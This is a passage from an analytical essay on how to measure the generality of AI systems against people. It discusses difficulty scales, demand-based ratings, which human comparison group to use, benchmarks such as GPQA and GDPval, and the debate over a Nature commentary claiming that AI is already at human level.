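| 10 rats, memory for smells | Number of smells | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| 419 classifiers, iris flowers | How many similar flowers belong to another species | 0.75 | −0.32 |
| The same classifiers and flowers | Number of steps a decision tree needs | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| 53 orangutans, physical reasoning | Scores of the orangutans | 0.74 | 0.13 |
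| People, chimpanzees and orangutans, a battery of tests | Scores of a reference group | 0.91 | 0.14 |

In the maze test, people tried to collect as many dots as possible on a route through a lattice. There were 23 mazes, whose difficulty depended on features such as size and number of steps. About 13 per cent of people had a normalised generality below zero, meaning they tended to do worse on easier mazes. They may have used strategies that suit only some mazes, such as staying near the middle. No single factor explained more than 12.3 per cent of the variance in the results, so there was no general factor, but some people still had very high normalised generality.

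The task in each letter series was to find the next letter or a missing one. The difficulty of a series was its Levin's Kt, which is the lowest sum of length and logarithm of running time for any computer program that generates the series. The 48 people had a mean of 0.45, so a measure defined without reference to people was a fair guide to what they would find hard. The mean for people and programs together was 0.41, which implies about 0.25 for the programs. Two programs that looked for arithmetic progressions were very capable but less general than most people, because they solved hard series that fitted their pattern but failed on simple series without it.

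On a set of simple learning tasks, a group of Q-learning agents (programs that learn from rewards by trial and error) was more general than a group of people, though the two groups had similar capability.

For object recognition, the data covered 1,472 people, five macaques and six neural networks. Each saw a distorted picture for a tenth of a second and then chose which of two clear pictures showed the same object. People were the most capable and the most general. On the easiest pictures, people and macaques always scored above 0.6, but none of the networks did. Capability and generality had a correlation of 0.92, but this is less impressive because it comes from only eight groups and a narrow range of difficulty. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues think the design of the experiment may have caused the correlation.

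The rats had to recognize a new smell among up to 72, and most did about equally well however many smells they had to remember. This casts doubt on the assumption that a rat's memory has a fixed capacity. Researchers rely on that assumption when they score this test, as they usually do, by counting a rat's correct answers before its first mistake.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues use the correlations between capability and generality to test Spearman's law of diminishing returns, according to which g matters less among more able people. In terms of their measures, the law predicts that more capable agents will be less general. They find a clear negative correlation only for the classifiers, and only with one measure of difficulty. Most of the other correlations are weak, which supports the claim that capability and generality are separate properties.

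The averages are harder to compare. For the orangutans and the group of three primate species, the method sets several pass marks for each task and counts higher marks as more difficult. An animal that reaches a high mark has also reached all the lower ones, so the scoring itself makes success fall as difficulty rises. This probably explains much of the gap between their averages (0.74 and 0.91) and the 0.31 for people in mazes.

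### Whose difficulty?

This measure of generality depends on the choice of difficulty scale, h. If an agent gets some questions right and others wrong, we can reorder the questions so that the ones it gets right come first. Its curve is then a perfect step and its spread is zero, however odd its abilities are. In the table of five agents, an agent that solves everything people find hard and nothing they find easy is in the bottom row if difficulty is based on what people find hard, but in the top row if it is based on what the agent finds hard. The scale therefore has to come from something other than the agent. This matters most for AI systems, which often fail at things that people find easy.

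When the difficulty scale is based on people, a system counts as general only if it tends to fail where people fail, which makes the measure similar to the jaggedness index. Most of the models that Haznitrama and colleagues tested did not struggle with the same versions of a task as people, so their normalised generality on those tests would probably be near or below zero. A score that low could mean that a model lacks a basic ability, or just that it does the task in an unusual way.

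A scale based on the tasks themselves would be more neutral. Such a scale worked for letter series, but it is much less clear how to calculate the complexity of comforting a friend or summarizing a contract. Reasonable scales can also rank the classifiers differently. When difficulty depended on similar flowers of other species, the most general classifier was a type of decision tree and the most capable was a neural network. When it depended on the number of steps in a decision tree, the most general was a support vector machine and the most capable was a linear discriminant.

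Using other AI systems to set the scale isn't reliable either, because the same benchmark can require different things of different models. *RubricOpt* (2026) estimates how much qualities such as valid reasoning and completeness matter on seven benchmarks for two sizes of the same model, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. The estimates for the two models correlated at 0.91 on school arithmetic but at −0.75 on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks. Valid reasoning mattered on five of the benchmarks for the smaller model and on only one for the larger. This evidence is indirect, since the estimates describe qualities of answers rather than the order in which questions become too hard.

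In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) consider the objection that a common scale is unrealistic because difficulty works differently in people and AI. They reply that the errors of the two do correlate if difficulty is measured well. In their examples, success falls along an S-shaped curve as additions or anagrams get harder, and as the time people need for a task increases. This is good evidence within one kind of task, but it doesn't show that a hard anagram and a hard addition belong at the same point on one scale.

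### Rating tasks by the demands they make

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), a group that includes Hernández-Orallo, ran a larger test of whether a common scale can work for AI. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* replaces the single scale of difficulty with 18, so that a question can be hard in one way and easy in another. Eleven scales cover general capabilities, such as logical reasoning and understanding other minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual a question is and how long it would take a competent person to answer.

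A written rubric for each scale describes levels from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more, with examples. GPT-4o used the rubrics to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, which produced 289,944 ratings. To check these ratings, five members of the team rated a sample of 900 and settled their larger disagreements by discussion. Agreement between the model and the team averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 is generally considered good.

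To estimate a model's ability on one scale, Zhou and colleagues plot its success rate at each level, using only questions that make no higher demand on any other scale. They fit an S-shaped curve to the results and take the area under it as the ability, as with Ψ. In the 2025 preprint of the study, they illustrate this with the natural-science knowledge of Meta's Llama-3.1-405B. About 3,800 questions qualified, and the model got 62 per cent of them right. Its ability was 4.3, so it had an even chance of correctly answering a question at that level. If a tester added hundreds of copies of each of the 699 level-5 questions, the model's average would fall below 40 per cent, but the curve and the ability would stay the same.

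These scales help explain why people make conflicting claims about whether language models can reason. DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B has abilities of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning, 4.3 in logical reasoning and 4.2 in inductive reasoning. It scored 90.5 per cent on one test of mathematical reasoning, GSM8K, whose school arithmetic problems typically demand levels 2, 1 and 0 respectively. It scored 13.3 per cent on another, the hard version of a set of olympiad problems, which demands about level 4 and sometimes 5. It scored 61.8 per cent on easier olympiad problems and 59.1 per cent on GPQA, a set of science questions. Its GPQA score was slightly lower, even though GPQA demands less reasoning, because GPQA also demands a lot of scientific knowledge.

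A benchmark's name is a poor guide to the domain it tests. Zhou and colleagues found that none of the 20 benchmarks both covered a good range of levels of what it claims to measure and kept other demands low. For example, a test of medical calculation mainly measured whether a model could find the relevant details in a long text.

Among the 15 models tested, a model's knowledge depended mostly on its size. Models that reason at length before answering did better at quantitative and logical reasoning, at picking out relevant information, and at understanding other minds, though only about 300 questions tested the last of these. The strongest model was OpenAI's o1, and the question set has very few good questions at level 5 or above, so testing the much stronger models of 2026 on it would reveal little about their limits.

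The ratings also predict which questions a model will get right. Zhou and colleagues trained a predictor for each model on the 18 ratings and on how hard a question's answer is to guess. They then measured how often the predictor gave a higher chance of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The average was 0.84 for questions like those in the training data, 0.81 for new tasks and 0.75 for new benchmarks. A language model that they trained to make the same predictions from the text of the questions also scored 0.84 on questions like those in its training data, but 0.79 on new tasks.

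This is the best evidence so far that a scale people can understand also describes what is hard for language models. It is not quite evidence that the same things are hard for models and people, because the predictors learn how each model responds to the ratings and could do well even if a model handled some high demands better than low ones. The fitted curves would tend to hide such a pattern, because Zhou and colleagues assume an S-shape and require success to be near zero at level 20. The 2021 measure requires neither, so it can detect an agent that fails easy questions and solves hard ones.

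The measurements of the 18 abilities also overlap. A question that demands level 4 in both logic and science counts towards both curves, and questions at higher levels of one ability can also demand more of the others. A model may therefore get a low score for logic partly because it lacks scientific knowledge.

### Putting the levels on a human scale

An ability of 4 in logic and an ability of 4 in science are equal only if the levels mean the same thing on every scale. Zhou and colleagues based the levels for knowledge on stages of education, from elementary school to graduate study. They estimated that about one person in 10^(l−1) could answer a question at level l, or one in a thousand at level 4, and used this as a rule of thumb for the other scales too.

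One of Zhou and colleagues' examples is the Sally–Anne test, in which Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the question is where Sally will look for it. They suggest that this may be level 4 for understanding other minds, but most five-year-olds pass it. If the rubric does put the test at level 4, then level 4 on that scale is far easier for people than level 4 in science. A model at the same level on both would then have a very uneven profile compared with people. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the scales still need proper calibration.

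Romero, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues attempt that calibration. They define the level of a question as −log_B(p), where p is the share of the world's population that would answer it correctly and B is a base estimated for each scale. A level-4 question would be answered correctly by one person in 10,000 if the base is 10, but by one in 81 if the base is 3. The estimated bases therefore show how much harder a given level is for people on one scale than on another.

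Nobody has given these questions to a representative sample of humanity, so Romero and colleagues start with published results from school tests, such as PISA and TIMSS, and from several other tests. They give a language model a description of the people who took each test and the share who answered correctly, then ask it to estimate the share for the whole world. The model has to allow for differences in age, schooling, language and health, and for how much adults forget. To check the method, they had the model predict a whole sample's results from those of a subgroup. The best versions made small errors and mostly kept the questions in the right order of difficulty. But this check doesn't cover the much harder step of going from test takers to everyone alive, including people who never went to school.

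On the recalibrated scales, current AI systems lead people by more in knowledge than in the other dimensions. The size of that lead is uncertain because it depends on the language model's estimates, but a larger lead in knowledge is plausible, since few people know much about more than one or two sciences, while a language model can learn about all of them from text.

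## Is a model general if it beats laypeople but trails experts?

Measuring a model's generality against people requires choosing which people it has to beat. The choice matters most for a model that knows more than most people about almost any subject, but less than experts in that subject.

The table shows hypothetical scores out of 100 in four text domains. A layperson scores 30 in each. A lawyer scores 80 in law and 30 in the other three domains, and specialists in those domains likewise score 80 in their own and 30 elsewhere. A model scores 60 in all four. The last row is the *composite human*, an imaginary person who matches the experts' score in every domain.

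| | Law | Medicine | History | Chemistry | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layperson | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Lawyer | 80 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 42.5 | 21.7 |
| Model | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Composite human | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 0 |

The model has a higher mean than any single person in the example, and it scores the same in every domain. Stricter averages widen its lead over the lawyer, whose geometric mean is only 38. But in every domain, somebody beats the model by 20 points. The model dominates the layperson, and the composite human dominates the model, but neither the model nor the lawyer dominates the other.

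As with agents A and B, the ranking depends on the weights, and the lawyer ranks above the model only if law has more than 60 per cent of the weight. Someone with a lawsuit will give law nearly all the weight and hire the lawyer, but a person who doesn't know what their next question will be about is better off with the model.

The comparison also depends on the number of domains. With n equally weighted domains, a person with one specialty has a mean score of 30 + 50/n. That is 42.5 for four domains and 31 for fifty, so on a long list an expert's mean is barely higher than a layperson's. The composite human scores 80 for any number of domains. A person with three specialties out of four would have a mean of 67.5 and overtake the model, but few people are experts in three fields.

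Now suppose that one adult in 200 is a specialist in each domain. The model then outscores 99.5 per cent of a representative sample of adults in each of the four domains, but none of that domain's specialists. The same answers can therefore look like superhuman breadth or mediocrity, depending on the comparison group.

### The people in the yardstick

Some proposals set the bar for generality close to a layperson's ability. In notes from the time of GPT-4, Matuschak called that model "a weak, slow, amnesiac AGI" because it usually did short intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-educated teenager. The restriction to short tasks matters because an amnesiac can do well on those.

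Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI with a well-educated adult and explicitly reject a composite human as the standard. Their tests cover abilities that many educated people have, not the "superhuman aggregate" of everything such people collectively know and can do. They call their target human-level AI, as opposed to "economy-level" AI. But even if many people have each ability on a list, few may have all of them, so the top of the scale is closer to a composite than the definition suggests.

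Burnell and colleagues propose a sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. This is a compromise between their aims of covering the full range of human ability and predicting how systems will do in real situations, which often call for knowledge that people acquire through schooling and adult life.

Morris and colleagues compare a system with adults who have the skill in question. In the example, this means lawyers in law and chemists in chemistry, so the model gets their lowest grade for AI. But the lawyer would do no better, because she too would be compared with chemists in chemistry and would match skilled adults in only one of the four domains. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* adds that the proposal doesn't specify which tasks to use or how to establish the human skill levels. The standard is moderate if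 the tasks are mostly things nearly every adult is skilled at, like writing a clear letter, but very high if they include drafting a merger agreement.

The strictest standard requires a system to match all human experts together. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) defines three levels of AGI. A general-purpose system is "weak" AGI if it performs at the average human level, "partial" AGI if it performs at expert level on most tasks, and "full" AGI if it can autonomously do roughly all human intellectual tasks at or beyond expert level.

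*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) uses a similar comparison to define superintelligence instead. It groups tasks into families and compares the agent with a team of experts in each. The agent's average lead, divided by the standard error of that lead, must reach a threshold such as 2. For example, if the agent leads by an average of 5 points over 100 tasks, and the lead has a standard deviation of 20 across tasks, the standard error is 20/√100 = 2 and the ratio is 2.5, which is enough. The agent must pass in every family and also be improving itself at an accelerating rate. Even so, many of these requirements for superintelligence are ones the other proposal sets for AGI, so two people could agree about everything a system can do and still disagree about whether to call it AGI or superintelligence.

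Expert level at all tasks is at least a clear standard. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that this definition remains coherent however uneven AI systems' abilities are, but that progress towards it is hard to interpret. A system that exceeds people in 80 per cent of domains may be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what is left. Counting domains can also understate progress. The model in the example has reached expert level in none of the four domains, but an improvement of 20 points in each would bring it to expert level in all of them.

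No individual matches the composite human, but an organization can. A firm with one specialist for each domain would score 80 in every domain, as long as each question reached the right person. The University of Western Australia's *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point* describes this collective capacity as the foundation of human intelligence. The composite is therefore a sensible standard for an employer who wants to know whether a model could replace a whole department, but a poor one for deciding whether a model is as intelligent as a person, because every person would fail it.

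The "human" score on a benchmark often comes from whoever was available. Romero and colleagues mention graduate students, the researchers' own collaborators and paid online workers. They also cite a review that found small samples, no estimates of uncertainty, and different test questions for people and models.

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, points out that a phrase like "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" doesn't specify which people, which tasks, or what access and effort the people are allowed. The paper then tests the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks against six positions on what AGI means. The claim holds only under the performance-based position. It fails under three others, can't be settled under an economic definition without evidence that AI replaces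 labour, and gets no yes-or-no answer under the last. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone, on evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the results reflect one reader's judgment. Still, the paper identifies a common shortcut of borrowing the phrase "well-educated adult" from a demanding set of tests that the systems haven't passed.

### How many people would pass?

Few people would score above the human median in all ten of DeepMind's faculties, so a system that did would not resemble an ordinary person. Half of people score above the median in any one faculty. If the ten faculties were independent, (1/2)¹⁰ of people, or 1 in 1,024, would do so in all of them.

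Because people's abilities correlate, the true share is higher. Suppose the scores are jointly normal and every pair of faculties has a correlation of 0.5. Each of a person's scores, measured from the median, is then proportional to G + eᵢ, where G is shared by all ten scores, eᵢ is specific to faculty i, and all these parts are independent with the same variance. The person is above the median in faculty i if eᵢ is greater than −G, and so passes the whole test if −G is lower than all ten e's. Since −G has the same distribution as each of the e's, all eleven values are equally likely to be the lowest, and the probability of passing is 1 in 11. With a correlation of 0.3, it falls to about 1 in 27.

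| Requirement | People who pass if faculties are independent | People who pass if every correlation is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Above the median in at least six of ten | 38% | 45% |
| Above the median in all ten | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 11 |
| At or above the 99th percentile in all ten | 1 in 10²⁰ | About 1 in 100,000 |

The difference between "most" and "all" is therefore much greater than it sounds. Nearly half of people pass the first test, but a sample of several hundred people would almost certainly include nobody who passed the last.

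Burnell and colleagues write that a system above the median in every faculty can match the cognitive capabilities of at least half the sample. This is true of each faculty separately, but the half it matches differs from one faculty to the next. If the correlations between faculties were 0.5, a system exactly at the median in every faculty would outscore only 1 person in 11 on all ten. Everyone else would beat it in at least one. Burnell and colleagues also describe a system at the 99th percentile in every faculty as able to match almost anyone. This is closer to the truth, though about 1 person in 15 would still beat it in at least one faculty.

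They also say that a system below the median in one or more faculties is likely to struggle in at least some real-world contexts. But on the same assumptions, ten people in eleven are below the median in at least one faculty, and we still consider them generally intelligent. A fairer test of whether a system is as complete as a person might be how far below the median its weakest faculty is. For someone of average general ability, again with correlations of 0.5, the lowest of ten scores is typically about 1.1 standard deviations below the mean, near the 14th percentile. A system whose weakest faculty was at that level would be as well rounded as an ordinary person, while one that couldn't remember anything from the previous day would be less well rounded.

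### Models against professionals

GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, nearly reproduces the lawyer's position with real people. Rein and colleagues, who released it in 2023, found that people who had or were working towards a doctorate in a question's field answered about 65 per cent correctly. Non-specialists got about 34 per cent, although they could search the internet and spent more than half an hour on a typical question. Each question has four options, so guessing would give 25 per cent.

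These non-specialists had similar qualifications in other fields, so they were not laypeople in the usual sense. The questions cover biology, physics and chemistry, so a chemist might score about 65 per cent in chemistry and 34 per cent in each of the other two, with a mean of 44 per cent. In 2023, GPT-4 scored 39 per cent, which was better than scientists scored outside their field, worse than they scored inside it, and slightly below the chemist's mean.

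The best models have since passed all of these marks. Romero and colleagues report that they score 85 to 88 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a harder selection of the questions, on which experts average about 70 per cent. So these models no longer trail even the composite human on short science questions. The experts' scores are now mainly a historical baseline, since they can't be used to distinguish between models that all exceed them.

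Answering multiple-choice questions is a small part of a scientist's job, though, and results on longer tasks are more mixed. Romero and colleagues also cite a 2025 evaluation of AI agents in which the best systems reached only 50 to 70 per cent of human performance. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* objects that claims about AI surpassing experts rest on benchmarks rather than extended assessments in real-life settings. One of its examples is OpenAI's statement that the best models were approaching the quality of industry experts' work.

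That statement comes from GDPval, a benchmark of realistic work that Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2025. Professionals in 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years' experience, wrote tasks based on their own jobs and produced the finished documents, spreadsheets or slides. A typical task took them about seven hours. Other members of the same occupation compared the professional's version with a model's without knowing which was which. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, was judged as good or better in just under 48 per cent of comparisons. In December 2025, OpenAI reported about 71 per cent for its own GPT-5.2.

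GDPval compares a model's work in each occupation with that of a professional from the same occupation, so it measures models against something like the composite human. No accountant in the study also had to do a nurse's tasks. A model that wins or ties half the time across all 44 occupations is therefore far broader than any of the people it is compared with. But GDPval compares finished pieces of work, which are only part of a worker's job. The professionals had already defined the tasks and gathered the files, and the model had one attempt, with no client to consult and no history with the employer.

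The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues published in October 2025, was much harder for AI. It consists of 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay. The median project had taken 11.5 hours and cost $200. The best agent produced work that a reasonable client would accept for only 2.5 per cent of the projects. Many of the projects called for video, sound or three-dimensional design, so the result is weaker evidence about text work than about work in other media. It is also a year old in a fast-moving field. Burnell and colleagues cite both benchmarks as examples of the deployment tests that a cognitive profile cannot replace.

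Whether a model beats experts can depend on the time allowed. In PaperBench, another benchmark from 2025, Starace and colleagues asked models to reproduce the results of machine-learning papers from scratch. On a subset of three papers, researchers with doctoral-level training reached 41 per cent after 48 hours, counting the best of three attempts, while OpenAI's o1 reached 27 per cent. However, o1 was ahead in the early hours. Its score is out of date because much stronger models have replaced it, but the change of leader supports the complaint in *The Relativity of AGI* that comparisons with "human level" have no fixed budget of resources.

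### The claim that human-level AI is already here

In a February 2026 *Nature* commentary, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued that it does. The four academics work in philosophy, linguistics and data science.

The commentary starts from a common informal definition of artificial general intelligence, quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. It argues that the problem lies in the phrase "a human". Duraisamy (2026), in *Artificial [jagged/operational] General Intelligence is here*, reads the commentary sympathetically and calls this a trap because, if "a human" means a composite of all experts, a standard meant to describe human intelligence excludes every individual human.

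Chen and his co-authors instead require breadth, meaning abilities in several domains such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning strong performance within those domains. According to Johnson, who describes the commentary for their university, they don't think a generally intelligent system needs to be perfect, master every task, work the way a human brain does or exceed human abilities. People can't control eight arms independently, as an octopus can, but this doesn't count against human intelligence.

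The commentary sorts the evidence into three tiers. The first requires basic literacy and adequate conversation, roughly the level of the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass as human over text. The second, expert level, requires gold-medal results in olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The third, superhuman level, requires revolutionary discoveries, which few people ever make. Chen and his co-authors judge that the best language models meet the first two. They add that we credit people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence. This is clearly true, since hardly anyone has an olympiad medal.

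Their point about expertise seems right. If trailing a chemist in chemistry showed that the model in the example lacked general intelligence, it would show the same about the lawyer. But this only removes an objection to calling the model general. People's strengths vary enormously, though their most basic abilities vary much less. The argument relies on the fact that no one is an expert in everything, so it doesn't apply to abilities that almost everyone has.

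Suppose a fifth domain tests whether someone remembers last week's work. Every adult, including the layperson and the lawyer, scores 80, and the model scores 10. The model's mean falls from 60 to 50, and the lawyer's rises from 42.5 to 50. The model also no longer dominates the layperson. GPT-5's zero for memory storage suggests that real models have had a gap of this kind, and doing well in olympiads doesn't close it. Whether the gap disqualifies a model from being general depends on how necessary one thinks such memory is. Many people wouldn't hire a person with severe amnesia for most jobs but would still say that person is generally intelligent.

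Duraisamy doesn't go as far as the commentary's conclusion, for a similar reason. He suggests the term "AjoGI" for systems that do many cognitive tasks at expert level but fail at some others. The added letters stand for "jagged" and "operational". He thinks AGI without the "j" isn't far away.

### The replies

Some critics say that the commentary changes its definition of AGI. In a comment on the Daily Nous article, Daniel Story notes that the commentary first defines AGI by the tasks humans can do but later dismisses the demand for a body as anthropocentric bias. Chen and his co-authors argue that people would call a disembodied alien intelligent if it communicated well by radio. Story replies that the alien may be intelligent but would not have AGI as they defined it, because it couldn't do human tasks that require controlling a body. The inconsistency is real, but the commentary could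 easily fix it by narrowing its claim to tasks that need no body, as the AGI score does.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus give a more substantial reply in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They argue that the term AGI originally meant robust, flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, and that high scores on known tests don't establish it. They say that current models lack persistent goals, struggle with long chains of reasoning, and depend on people to set their tasks and correct their work. Marcus also helped develop the AGI score, so he accepts an individual adult as the standard but disagrees with the commentary about whether models meet it.

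They support this with a comparison of how people and language models judged the reliability of news sources. The final classifications often agreed. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models still classified the source confidently. An ordinary accuracy score hides this weakness, but a test of metacognition could measure it, so it belongs in a profile and isn't evidence that profiles are the wrong approach.

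Quattrociocchi and colleagues' economic evidence is weaker. They cite an estimate that AI will raise total productivity by at most 0.66 per cent over ten years, and a report that only a minority of firms see meaningful returns. Productivity depends on how firms reorganize their work, on prices and on regulation, as well as on how capable the models are. Productivity growth would be a reasonable test of economy-level AI, but not of whether a model is as general as a well-educated adult, because one such adult doesn't measurably raise national productivity.

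Other critics think no amount of good performance would be enough. *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (Salvaggio, 2026) traces the commentary's claim to functionalism, a theory of mind that has influenced thinking about AI since Turing. Catholic World Report's *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence* similarly argues that the commentary begs the question, because one has to define intelligence before deciding whether a machine has it.

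The philosopher Tim Maudlin gives the clearest version of this objection in another comment on the Daily Nous article. He argues that a large enough table of stored answers could in principle pass any typed test, but nobody would call the table intelligent. He agrees that we infer other people's intelligence from their behaviour, but says we also know that they produce that behaviour in roughly the way we do. He compares this with buying fruit, where a glance is normally enough to tell that an apple grew on a tree, unless we know somebody has been making convincing imitations.

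Using a profile of abilities doesn't resolve Maudlin's objection, since his table of stored answers would get full marks in every domain. His example shows that broad performance doesn't logically guarantee intelligence. Its implications for actual models are less clear, because they can't store an answer to every possible question and so must have some way of dealing with new ones. Chen and his co-authors could also accept Maudlin's view of evidence and argue that success on enough unfamiliar problems makes stored answers a poor explanation.

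In *AI and the human mind*, a short reply in *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) says that the commentary treats both people and models as black boxes, though only people are. We don't fully understand how the human mind produces behaviour, but we know that language models work by statistically optimizing text prediction. Vannacci argues that this is sufficient to explain what they do, so the explanation doesn't need to include intelligence. Establishing AGI would require behaviour that the known mechanism couldn't fully account for.

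Being able to explain how a system works doesn't show that it lacks intelligence. If it did, no machine that its builders understood could count as intelligent, and people would stop counting as intelligent once we could fully explain how neurons produce behaviour. Knowing how a model was trained also doesn't tell us how well it will do in a given domain, which is why people test it.

The remaining critics question whether "general intelligence" is a property that either people or models could have. *Turing cycles* (2026) calls human-level intelligence a "grab bag of abilities" and answers the commentary's question yes in one sense and no in another. The commentary assumes that humans have general intelligence, on the grounds that the alternative is too disconnected from most discussion of AI. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, also commenting on the Daily Nous article, doubts that Turing would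 have agreed with this assumption. Turing had a precise idea of universality for computation, a machine that can do anything that any other such machine can do, but it isn't clear that he would have applied it to intelligence. The psychologist Alison Gopnik goes further, writing in Scientific American that "There's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural", because different problems require different abilities and some of these abilities are in tension.

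If Gopnik is right, the commentary's premise and conclusion both fail. But comparisons of breadth would still be valid. Across the four text domains, the model in the example can do more kinds of things reasonably well than the lawyer can, even if neither is general in any absolute sense.

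## Can the same tests compare people and machines?

That example compares the layperson, the lawyer and the model only on tasks that people do, and only in text. Both restrictions help determine which of them does best.

### Domains from human life

A list of human abilities can show where a machine falls short of people, but it covers little of what machines can do and people can't. Burnell and colleagues point out that AI systems already have abilities with no human equivalent, such as perceiving a scene with lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. Their ten faculties don't yet include these abilities. Even for abilities that people share, a percentile doesn't show how far a machine exceeds the best person in the sample. A system that narrowly beats everyone at arithmetic gets the same percentile as one that never makes a mistake with thousand-digit numbers.

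According to an argument on an online forum, benchmarks vastly underestimate language models because they test only the few predictions that interest people, and GPT-4 had arguably already passed human intelligence. Language models learn mainly by predicting the next word of a text (strictly, the next token, which may be part of a word), and even GPT-2, from 2019, was better at this than people. If a text begins "It was a rainy day in Nairobi, the capital of", people care about the next word because it depends on a fact about the world. But in training, the model gets just as much credit for predicting "capital" after "the".

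The example shows that human-centred lists leave out some abilities, but not that GPT-4 was more intelligent on some objective scale. Any machine looks superhuman on a list of what its builders designed it to do, as a pocket calculator would on a list of sums. It is also unclear whether next-word prediction should count as one domain or thousands, since predicting the next word of a recipe requires different knowledge from predicting the next word of a proof.

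Extending the previous section's example shows how much the list matters. The layperson scores 30 and the model 60 in each of four text domains. We can add two physical tasks, making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen and folding laundry, on which the layperson scores 80 and the model scores 0 because it has no body. We can then add next-word prediction and summarizing a long book within a minute, on which the model scores 80 and the layperson 10.

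| Domains on the list | Layperson's mean | Model's mean | Who dominates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four text domains | 30 | 60 | The model |
| The same, plus two physical tasks | 46.7 | 40 | Neither |
| All of these, plus two tasks that suit machines | 37.5 | 50 | Neither |

The lead changes twice, although neither agent's abilities have changed. The physical tasks also make the model's profile uneven, raising its standard deviation from 0 to 28. Dominance is more stable in one respect, because once each agent leads in some domain, adding more domains cannot make either one dominate the other.

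Restricting the comparison to text is reasonable if the question is about text, such as whether a model could take over a firm's correspondence. It is harder to defend as a test of general intelligence, because the physical tasks that people find easy take a lot of computation. This is known as Moravec's paradox, and it is why computers mastered chess long before they could walk across a cluttered room. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, 2026) reproduces a classification of human brain functions into three tiers by how far AI has progressed with them. Language and visual perception are in the top tier, motor coordination is in the middle, and touch, social reasoning and lifelong learning are at the bottom.

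Mineault and colleagues think AI profiles are uneven because training data are uneven. Text on the internet records what people concluded, but seldom how they noticed a mistake or changed their approach. The researchers also find that the benchmarks AI companies report for new models underrepresent the abilities this text seldom shows. If so, a list of domains compiled from existing benchmarks would favour machines, while a list compiled from human psychology would leave out abilities that only machines have.

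### Are people general?

In December 2025, the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". He argued that the term just means human-level intelligence, and that people are highly specialized but don't notice it. His example was chess, which he said people are terrible at because they can't hold enough possible moves in memory. Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He found it more remarkable that people had invented chess at all, as well as science and the Boeing 747, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* describes the exchange.

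*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, develops his side. It argues against two reasons for calling people general. The first is that an educated adult can do a wide range of things, such as planning, moving around and thinking abstractly. The paper calls this circular, because people chose the range. The second is that people can specialize in almost anything, from medicine to plumbing. The paper replies that people adapt well only to tasks close to those that evolution prepared them for. Even Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the greatest chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards, since it isn't hard to write a program that plays far better.

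The circularity is a problem, but a person can lose to a specialist in one domain and still be broader than that specialist. Carlsen can also cook, drive and hold a conversation, so the chess example doesn't show that people are narrow. Likewise, the model's loss to the lawyer at law doesn't show that the model is narrow.

Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no learning method does better than any other on average over all possible problems. For example, a learner might see the first two digits of a three-digit binary string and have to predict the third. If all eight strings are equally likely, the third digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, whatever the first two are. Predicting that it will match the second digit is therefore right half the time, and so is predicting that it will differ.

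The result depends on treating all strings as equally likely. If 000 and 111 each have a probability of 1/4, and the other six strings have 1/12 each, then "repeat" is right for 000, 111, 011 and 100. Its chance of success is 1/4 + 1/4 + 1/12 + 1/12 = 2/3, and the chance for "switch" is 1/3. Hernández-Orallo (2016) argues in *AI Evaluation* that people often misapply the theorem for this reason. It covers only cases where every possible problem is included and shuffling the problems wouldn't change their probabilities. Real problems come from physical laws and living things, so they have regularities that a good method can exploit. He adds that for optimization problems, the advantage any method can gain this way seems to be very small.

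The theorem doesn't favour specialists either, because a specialized method has the same average performance over all problems as a general one. Goldfeder and colleagues therefore need their other argument, that a system with finite energy has less for each task as the number of tasks grows. This is true if the tasks have nothing in common, but the more they overlap, the less extra energy each new one needs. Someone who learns to drive a blue car needs no extra practice to drive a red one, and arithmetic is useful in both physics and bookkeeping.

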